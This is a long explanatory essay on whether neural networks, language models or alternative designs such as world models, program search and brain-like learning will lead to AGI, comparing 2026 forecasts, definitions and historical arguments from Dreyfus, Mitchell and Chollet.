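# Can neural networks lead to general intelligence? The disagreement among people who expect AGI soon

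## The question, and who disagrees about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do nearly all the intellectual work a human can. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs that get their abilities mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many researchers and company heads expect AGI within about ten years, and a few think it is already here. They disagree about what it takes. Some expect neural networks to reach AGI with more computation, more data and modest design changes. Others expect AGI about as soon, but think today's networks lack something that making them larger will not supply, so AGI needs a major new idea or a different kind of system.

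### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. It is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score for each possible label.

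The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is (the "loss"), calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that controls how far the weight moves. For example, if a network has a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −8, so with η at 0.05 the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

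Kinds of training differ in where the measure of error comes from. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, such as the labels on a million photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being given right answers and sometimes gets a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The laboratory DeepMind trained a system this way on the Atari game Breakout. It played poorly after 100 games, matched any human after 300 and was better than all of them after 500, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, an October 2026 profile of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.

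Nobody has to supply the right answers for text prediction, because the next word of any existing text is already there. The network gives a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. If a text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of about 0.1. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained this way on an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The models of 2026 have had all three kinds of training, which matters for later claims about what "language models" cannot do.

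### What people mean by AGI

How near AGI is depends a good deal on how people define it. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this definition into two conditions, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do the work without a person directing every action. In the profile that Mint carried, Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

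François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a given task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much practice it had.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his statement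 to a definition, a test or a threshold. In 2023, however, Huang had defined AGI as software that passes tests of ordinary human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, as HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* notes. By that standard, his claim is easy to understand.

Whether Astra meets the Charter's standard of outperforming people at most paid work is open at best. Business Standard gives OpenAI's figures for the model: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. These scores do not show how an office worker would have done on the same tasks, but the last is lower than one would expect from a system that met the standard.

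Astra does better by Chollet's standard. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score came from a setup that let the model keep its reasoning between moves. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, it scored 62.7 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the test, does not count even a full score as proof of AGI, because the test environments are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

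Hassabis, a month after Astra's launch, still placed AGI in the future. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein test. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the cut-off is 1901 and the target is the discoveries of 1905. Either version is harder for present methods than it looks, and would test how well a system learns from limited data as well as its originality, because the text that survives from before those dates is a small fraction of what language models now train on.

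Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for decades, thinks Astra meets one or two of ten criteria for AGI, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) adds that Marcus drew up the criteria with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and that they are a proposal, not an accepted standard. Nobody in this dispute denies Astra's scores, but they use "AGI" to mean different things.

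People can agree that an AGI should be able to build a company and still disagree about whether an AI has done so. Huang said in a podcast earlier in 2026 that he thought AGI had been achieved, and according to HotNews.ro, the definition under discussion was an AI able to build a valuable company. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, also uses the example of building a company. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) requires the system to write the business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human intervention at any point. He judged the AI of mid-2025 to be nowhere near that.

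### When, by what route, and on what evidence

Definitions aside, arguments about AGI tend to conflate three questions: when it will arrive, what approach will lead to it, and what should count as evidence about either. A person can be confident about one and have no idea about another.

Forecasts that start from computing power show the connection between date and route most clearly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), combines three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on chips, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Genewein and colleagues round the product of these trends, 11.25, down to ten. If the trends hold, "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows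 about tenfold a year, a thousandfold over three years and ten-billionfold over ten. They think AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less".

Predicting the date of AGI from the growth of computation assumes that more computation will keep producing more of the relevant abilities, which is a claim about the route to AGI. Genewein and colleagues write that progress under the current paradigm might just as well run into limits by the end of the decade. Byrnes rejects this way of predicting the date. He expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm so different that today's curves relating computation to performance, which he does not dispute, will not apply to it.

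It is harder to say what counts as evidence, as the two Astra scores show. The network had the same weights in both runs, but the setups differed in how much of its own reasoning it could keep. Someone who wants to know whether a system with a neural network at its centre can find its way in an unfamiliar environment will look at the 99.9 per cent. Someone who suspects that these networks lack a proper memory, and that engineers are building one around them, will find the 62.7 per cent more telling. Both readings are defensible, but most of the dispute about perception and games is over a further question, which is whether success in such environments is any evidence of general intelligence.

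### The routes

The people who expect the most from present methods think no single missing idea stands in the way of AGI. The clearest example is Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he bases his expectations on how smoothly models have improved over the years as companies have put more computation into them. OpenAI's leaders act on a similar view. Fried reported that the company trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run so far. Brockman called the result a generational leap.

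Hardly anyone thinks that language models will change only in size. Byrnes guesses that over 95 per cent of the people who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He writes that many of them, if asked directly, grant that the algorithms might change in important ways, but answer every other question about the future as though they won't. Byrnes is an opponent of this attitude, and there is a better case for it than he allows. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small improvements that add up, and much less to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models are built on. If small improvements have been arriving steadily for ten years, a forecaster can expect more of them without knowing what the next one will be.

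Hassabis holds a similar view. He expects AGI to grow out of present networks, but he has said in several interviews that it may need one or two further breakthroughs. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in April 2026 he listed what was missing: continual learning (today's models do not update their knowledge as they encounter new things), memory over long tasks, reasoning (a model that solves hard mathematics can still make elementary mistakes), and greater consistency.

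His forecast has meanwhile shortened. According to Tom's Guide, in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, possibly sooner. According to the October profile, he gave a range of three to five years earlier in 2026 and now gives two or three. The Free Press Journal warns that outlets disagree about the steps in between, but the direction is clear enough. The list of gaps is half a year older than the latest forecast, so the two should not be read as a single statement. He may now think that the gaps have begun to close, or that they are still open and will close soon.

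In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, Yann LeCun said that language models are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He had led AI research at Meta for twelve years before leaving to found AMI Labs, for which he reportedly raised a billion dollars, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). One of his arguments compares how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, because video is far more repetitive than text and so carries much less information per byte, but it shows how much a child learns about the physical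 world without reading.

His alternative is a network that learns a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The design is called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network turns part of the input, such as the first seconds of a video, into a short list of numbers. A second network uses that list to predict the list for the next few seconds, and the loss is the difference between the predicted list and the real one. Because the loss does not depend on the exact pixels, the network does not have to predict details such as the position of every leaf in the wind. A network that gave the same list for every input would predict perfectly but represent nothing, so designers add constraints that force the lists to differ.

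Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also doubts language models without giving up on neural networks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led AlphaGo at DeepMind, argued that learning from human-made data is reaching its limits and that the next systems should learn mostly from what happens when they act. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning for as long as it runs and learns to predict what will happen next in the world, rather than what a person would say next, as a language model does. The scaling camp often quotes his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, but Sutton thinks that training on human text is itself a way of building in human knowledge.

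Others look for a different paradigm. Byrnes expects "brain-like AGI". He argues that one brain design, without modification, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for it fit into the genome and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. In his view, the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface, and nobody yet knows how it works. So at least one undiscovered algorithm can reach general intelligence. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge but leaves it unclear how they would go beyond it. As an example, he says that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language when they had none around them, and that a language model trained without any grammatical text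 would not create one.

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. He also guesses that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence.

The argument from the brain is a good reason to think that another route to AGI exists, but it does not show that language models cannot get there. Byrnes says openly that he believes they cannot, and that he does not argue for this in the essay. In a detailed comment on the essay, a reader disputes another step, pointing out that the core of a modern language model is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet getting from there to present systems still took years of research. The commenter also expects early, clumsy versions of a brain-like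 system to come first, and people to combine them with language models. If that happens, it will be hard to tell even afterwards whether AGI came from "a different paradigm" or "one further idea".

Chollet proposes program search. A program here is a short explicit procedure, such as "find the largest shape and mirror it". Given a few examples of a puzzle and its solution, the system generates candidate programs, runs them, and keeps one that reproduces all the examples. The resulting program is exact, and finding it takes only a handful of examples where a network might need thousands. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs ten steps long. Chollet would use a neural network to predict which candidates are worth trying, so his approach also includes one.

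Neurosymbolic systems similarly divide the work between neural networks, which handle perception and association, and a symbolic part, which handles rules, variables and logical deduction. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) was a small working example. Its language model suggested auxiliary lines for a geometry problem, and a deduction program did the proving. Among people who expect AGI soon, the best-known builder of such hybrids is Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI". His Hyperon project combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs. Marcus has argued for hybrids for much longer, but he doesn't share Goertzel's timeline for AGI.

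### The forecasts side by side

| Person | Route | Latest forecast | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Scaling present networks | AGI is here, in his personal view | September 2026, Fried |
| Dario Amodei | Scaling present networks | As little as one or two years away, possibly much longer | January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| Demis Hassabis | Present networks and one or two further ideas | Two to three years | October 2026, Mint |
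| Yann LeCun | Networks that learn world models | Years at least, perhaps a decade | October 2024, a public talk |
| Richard Sutton | Networks that learn from experience | One chance in four by 2030, even odds by 2040 | Talks about a decade ago |
| Steven Byrnes | Brain-like AGI | "Probably 5 to 25 years" | Mid-2025, Byrnes |
| François Chollet | Program search guided by networks | About five years | August 2025, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel |
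| Ben Goertzel | Neurosymbolic hybrid | Three to eight years | Early 2024, a conference in Panama |

The forecasts in the third column rest on different definitions. The Free Press Journal reports at second hand that Amodei, speaking at Davos in January 2025, expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Hassabis's standard is the full range of human cognition, so the two men agree less than their similar numbers suggest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in August 2026 and said that we are practically in the singularity already, a word that usually means runaway technological change. According to HotNews.ro, almost nobody in the field agrees with him.

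LeCun, Sutton, Byrnes, Chollet and Goertzel gave their dates before Astra's results and may have changed them since. But nearly every approach has supporters who have forecast AGI soon. Chollet and Goertzel, who want AI systems to include programs or logic, named dates not far from those of people who mainly want bigger networks. Byrnes and Sutton are borderline cases. Only the early part of Byrnes's range falls within ten years, and he doubted that anyone would reach AGI in under five.

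Marcus does not belong in the table because he does not expect AGI soon. He is a critic of the case for neural networks. The same is true of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Genewein and colleagues cite for the view that AGI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. LeCun is harder to place. He thinks human-level AI is possible and is trying to build it, but in his public appearances he has mostly said that other people's dates are too early.

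### "Neural networks cannot" and "language models cannot"

LeCun still supports neural networks but argues that predicting text is the wrong task for them, though press reports often present him as having turned against his own invention. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In the late 1980s he built the convolutional network, an image-processing design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. JEPA also consists of neural networks, and its developers train them like any other network, by making small adjustments to the weights.

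"Language models cannot reach AGI" is therefore a much weaker claim than "neural networks cannot", and LeCun and Sutton accept the first but deny the second. Marcus, Chollet and Goertzel roughly hold a position between the two, that networks cannot reach AGI alone. Each of them wants a network inside a larger system that also searches or reasons with explicit symbols. Almost no one named here defends the strongest claim, that networks will have no important part in AGI. Even Byrnes, who might seem closest to it, takes as his model the brain, which is itself a network of neurons, though its units and its way of learning differ from the artificial kind. He says that the next paradigm may well be another variety of machine learning, and objects only to calling it "just" another variety.

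The difference determines what a piece of evidence shows. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, contained no language model, so its victory supports networks combined with search and isn't evidence about text prediction. A chatbot that forgets a correction by the next day fails because its developers fix its weights when training ends. That failure counts against the way companies now build and run language models, but not against a network whose weights keep changing.

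The weaker claim has become harder to test because the meaning of "language model" has changed. A 2026 model may take in images, act in a web browser, keep notes and train by trial and error, so if one succeeds, either side can decide afterwards whether it still counts as a language model. Byrnes avoids this ambiguity by using the term for the whole family of such models. He predicts that they will fall short of superintelligence even with images and video, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and any amount of supporting software. He concedes that he could be wrong, and thinks that we will find out "quite soon".

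## From success on one task to general intelligence

When a neural network does something no machine has done before, many people expect AGI sooner. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. One family of methods, neural networks trained on data, has mastered one task after another.
2. People used to think that those tasks needed intelligence.
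3. The networks keep improving as developers give them more computation.
4. So the same methods will master the remaining tasks too, and lead to AGI.

Experts relied on this extrapolation argument long before neural networks worked well. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A year later he and two colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), compared such claims with the programs' results. The team's chess program, one of the successes behind the forecast, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Simon's programs followed hand-written rules, so their failure is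 weak evidence about neural networks, but it shows that early successes can mislead even experts.

A more recent version of this argument appears in a comment on Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), which argued that AGI was very unlikely within ten years. The commenter, Matthew, thought that a generally intelligent system is one that does many kinds of cognitive task and coordinates them efficiently. He thought intelligence grows with computation, because the main ideas of machine learning were decades old but had worked well only once fast parallel training became common. Nearly all the progress he considered relevant had come in the previous ten years, so he expected machines to surpass humans at more and more tasks until none were left.

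### Whether the tasks needed intelligence

Neural networks have mastered many tasks in the sense that they score high on tests. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. When programs outscored people on a test of "reading comprehension", the press ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But such tests cover only a limited version of the ability, and programs can often find the right answers from statistical patterns without having the ability.

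By 2016 the same learning procedure worked on photographs, speech, translation and Atari games, but developers normally trained a separate network for each, so a network that labelled photographs could do nothing else. A single language model in 2026, with one set of weights, can answer questions, write programs and operate a computer. The premise that one family of methods works on many tasks is therefore much stronger now than when some of its best-known critics attacked it.

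One of those critics was Luke Hewitt, whom Vice identified as a doctoral student in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. In *The Unreasonable Reputation of Neural Networks*, an essay published on MIT's Thinking Machines blog on 12 January 2016, Hewitt argued that a machine's surprising success at a task may show that the task was easier than people had supposed, and reveal little about how intelligent the machine is.

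His main example was checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM started writing a checkers program in the early 1950s. It learned from its own wins and losses and soon began beating Samuel, as American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. It later beat a former Connecticut champion. The program looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and used the scores to choose a move. Dreyfus explains that this works so well in checkers because there are only two kinds of move, captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program can follow every line of play as far as twenty moves ahead. A program can beat the best human players this way without being able to do anything else, yet many researchers took the checkers programs of Samuel's time for a huge leap towards human-level reasoning.

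Hewitt's other example was closer to today's language models. A program trained on text can represent each word as a list of numbers, and simple arithmetic on these lists can solve analogies. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Hewitt was impressed, but suspected that the result reflected the meaning contained in the statistics of text more than the model's ability. He first wrote that the model was a recurrent network, then corrected himself: it was a much simpler model that learned to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other from pairs that don't. The correction supports his suspicion, because a task that a very simple model can do is unlikely to need much intelligence.

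Of the two examples, searching through moves remained a technique for games and similar problems, while learning from text, with far larger networks, led to the most general AI systems that exist. Hewitt had claimed only that neither success necessarily led to machine intelligence, and he was logically right. But nobody in 2016 could have used his objection to predict which method would lead further. He also had a more specific doubt, because networks had succeeded only where they had enormous numbers of examples, while people often reason from a few. Researchers can directly test whether networks lack this ability.

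In his 2019 paper, Chollet explains why people misjudge tasks in this way. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but not in a machine that acquired the skill another way. In 1973 Simon's colleague Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluating positions and several kinds of learning. That is true of people, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves, and its designers learned little about human thought from building it. Chollet concludes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general".

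### What more data and computation buy

Chollet thinks developers can give a system more skill without making it more intelligent. One way is to build knowledge into it. An engineer can work out how to solve a certain type of IQ-test question and write the solution as a program. The program will get a high score, but the engineer did the thinking, and the program is useless for any other type of question. Chollet thinks it is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

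The other way is to supply more data. Chollet's example is a video game program that stores a great many situations in a table, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. Each new entry improves its play, but it still handles unfamiliar situations by copying the nearest entry, however different that entry is.

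Such a table quickly becomes impractical outside games. If ten features of a situation matter and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. A computer also can't rerun a real street as often as necessary, the way it can a game. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million examples were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitating recorded driving. In 2019, he thought deep networks were essentially sophisticated tables of this kind.

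His definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning is meant to discount skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive experience. Roughly, for each task the system learns, we divide how hard it is to generalise to that task by the built-in knowledge and experience the system needed, then average the results over all the tasks. Two systems with the same skill can therefore differ enormously in intelligence. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for instance, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play.

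Chollet also distinguishes between degrees of generalisation. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs is "local", because the task is the same and the pictures resemble those in training. Making coffee in any kitchen would be "broad", and handling entirely new kinds of task, as people do, is "extreme". To measure anything beyond the local kind, a test must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can collect the right data or build in the right knowledge beforehand. Adding more tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all.

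There are reasonable objections to Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and finds that Chollet's is hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that a test built on it may end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle.

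The definition also matters less to someone who only wants the work done. Chollet grants that measuring performance on a task is appropriate when the task is the goal. If developers could train a system to be skilled enough at every kind of paid work, it would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI however inefficiently it had learned. But much of this work involves situations nobody foresaw, so no one can collect training data for them in advance.

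So continued gains from more computation do not show whether systems are getting better at generalising. Chollet accepted that methods based on deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly, but he said that high scores alone could not demonstrate it. Results in unfamiliar environments, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, are better evidence of generalisation than another record on a familiar test.

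### The first-step fallacy

Even if each success is real progress on some task, it may not be progress towards AGI. Two editors of an early AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. He asked whether AI researchers were on a continuum, where each step is harder but still possible, or faced a gap their methods could not cross. Mitchell lists the assumption of a continuum from narrow to general intelligence as the first of her four fallacies about AI. She traces its name, the "first-step fallacy", to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Her examples include admirers calling Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence.

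Dreyfus's best example was machine translation. Researchers had built mechanical dictionaries by 1954 and believed that a working translator was close. Bar-Hillel wrote that they had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few left were very hard. In the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the work, which mainly showed that grammar and meaning were more complex than anyone had suspected.

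A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, so identifying the fallacy doesn't show that there is a gap, and Dreyfus was wrong about where one lay. He thought that digital computers could manage activities such as chess and Go only to a small extent, because a good player's sense of danger depends on the whole position and any attempt to define it for a program would become circular. Deep Blue, which was built on the kind of search he was criticising, proved him wrong about chess. According to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a hostile reply from MIT, Dreyfus also claimed that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

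These two cases support opposite sides of the argument. Computers came to play chess well through many improvements to search and much faster machines, as an optimist in 1960 might have extrapolated. They came to translate well only after researchers replaced hand-written dictionaries and rules with neural networks. Someone who predicted in 1955 that machines would translate was right, but was wrong to think that a better mechanical dictionary would be enough. People who expect AGI soon but by a different route think that general intelligence, like translation, will require replacing the current approach.

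Dreyfus's conclusion can be used to argue for neural networks. He thought that progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion of a machine that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components have no simple, easily described function. This describes neural networks fairly well, although today's networks run on the digital computers whose limits Dreyfus thought he had found.

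Mitchell's objection is more recent, but later models have complicated it too. GPT-3's successors use the same basic approach and can do much more, so GPT-3 was at least a first step towards wider ability, whether or not the approach eventually produces AGI. Chollet also disagrees with her about the continuum. He thinks that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and that AI has slowly progressed from no generalisation towards broad generalisation. But he thinks it is a mistake to measure that progress by skill, since a system can become much more skilled without generalising any better.

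### How much a success should change one's mind

A success can be weak evidence without being worthless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what its strength depends on:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the success if the method leads to AGI ÷ probability of the success if it does not)

If someone gives neural networks a 20% chance of leading to AGI, the odds are 1 to 4. A network then masters a new task. If the probability of this success was 0.9 for a method that leads to AGI and 0.6 for one that doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. They become 1.5 to 4, which is a chance of about 27%. If the probabilities were instead 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 9 and become 9 to 4, or about 69%. The second increase is larger only because a method that doesn't lead to AGI was less likely to master the task.

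Hewitt objects that people underestimate this number because they don't know how easy the task is. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy or hard. A method that leads to AGI has a 90% chance of mastering it either way, but a method that doesn't has a 90% chance if the task is easy and only a 10% chance if it is hard. Success then raises the probability that the method leads to AGI from 20% to about 31%, and the probability that the task was easy from 50% to about 78%.

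That also limits the objection. Someone who responds to every success by deciding the task was easy, and never becomes more optimistic about the method, is usually making a mistake. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a failure would have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 6%. Anyone who would have counted a failure against neural networks has to count the success in their favour, even if only by a few percentage points.

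Similar successes tend to have the same cause, so they usually shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. If they were separate, ten successes, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the estimate from 20% to about 94%. But suppose that even if networks never lead to AGI, there is a 60% chance that they can master any task with plentiful data and a clear score. If all ten tasks are of this kind, the first success shows that networks can master such tasks, and the other nine are then to be expected whether or not networks lead to AGI. The ten together therefore have about the same ratio as the first alone, and the estimate stays near the 27% it reached after the first success.

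Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that, after the first success, a method that leads to AGI had a 0.99 probability of succeeding on each of the other nine tasks, and a method that doesn't had a 0.95 probability. All ten successes together would then raise the estimate to about 35%. Researchers also pick tasks on which they expect networks to do well, which makes each success weaker evidence. A success on a very different kind of task, especially one that critics had said networks could not do, is stronger evidence than another success of the same kind.

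Supporters of neural networks can reply that this understates their evidence. Programmers deserve most of the credit if they write ten special programs for ten tasks, but it is harder to credit people for the success of one learning method that masters all ten with little adjustment. This is a good reply, and it makes the record of neural networks better evidence than that of the hand-written programs of the 1960s. But a general method can still produce narrow systems. Chollet's lookup table is also a general method, since anyone can fill it with data for any game, yet each filled table can play only the game it was filled for.

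The strongest evidence that a method leads to AGI would be one trained system that does well at tasks nobody prepared it for. In 2018, for example, Baumann said he would count it as ground-breaking if a program played many games well after training on only one. A method that doesn't lead to AGI would be much less likely to produce such a result.

### Whether general intelligence is a bundle of skills

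The objections so far assume that general intelligence is more than skill at particular tasks, which some people deny. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, described the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. After Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that there was no "Grand Unified Theory of Thought" on the horizon, and that progress in chess had come from many small improvements (McDermott, 1997, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*). If general intelligence is a collection of skills, the tree-climber comparison is wrong, because every new skill is part of the goal.

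Matthew defended a similar view by arguing that natural selection builds things in small steps. The brain must therefore have grown by adding parts that each helped with survival or reproduction, and no special ingredient can have suddenly made everything work together. This conclusion does not follow, because natural selection could also have gradually built a powerful general way of learning, which is roughly what Byrnes thinks the cortex is.

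Chollet thinks the mind is probably neither a set of fixed programs nor a blank slate that can learn anything equally well. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to do well at swimming and other sports, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but no single organ produces it and even the fittest person cannot live at the bottom of the sea. Human intelligence is limited too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. So an AGI would not need to be able to solve every possible problem, which slightly supports the bundle view. But people also learn skills that nobody had when the brain evolved, such as playing the piano, and anyone who holds the bundle view has to explain how.

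The bundle view also supports early dates for AGI less than it may seem to. Baumann pointed out that if intelligence consists of many separate skills, AI has to make progress on many of them. A sudden breakthrough in one skill would not improve the others.

Another commenter, Brian, agreed with Matthew that a system able to coordinate a wide variety of skills would be an AGI, but he thought that coordinating them was plausibly the hardest part of building one. Matthew had offered to bet that AI would pass one narrow test after another, and Brian replied that he might well agree with that prediction, since such tests don't measure coordination. He gave the example of a corporate executive. Programs can do many parts of the job, but doing all of it as well as a person means deciding which part matters now, using the results of one part in another, and noticing when a plan has stopped working.

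A system can be good at each step of a job but bad at the whole job. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A person who makes as many mistakes may still finish the job by noticing and fixing them. Good coordination includes this ability to recover, which a test that scores each step separately does not measure. Tests of longer work, such as AutomationBench, come closer to what Brian had in mind, though their tasks are still much shorter and better defined than an executive's job.

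Matthew conceded the point at once, if coordination could be treated as its own task. He had defined AGI as a system that reaches roughly human level in nearly every precisely specified domain. Seven months later he saw a larger problem with this definition: a system could meet it by doing well on many different narrow tests and still not be general enough to start automating people's work.

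## Perception as evidence

Image recognition probably did more than any other task to persuade people that neural networks were a general method. Programmers had spent decades writing rules for recognising objects in photographs, with poor results. In the early 2010s, networks learned to do it from examples.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network, the design LeCun built in the late 1980s, processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that the network moves across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. Where the pixels on the left have a brightness of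 10 and those on the right 200, the result is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. Where the brightness is even, the result is zero.

Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide that edges matter. Using the same filter everywhere also greatly reduces the number of weights. A unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528, while a three-by-three filter covering all three colours needs 27.

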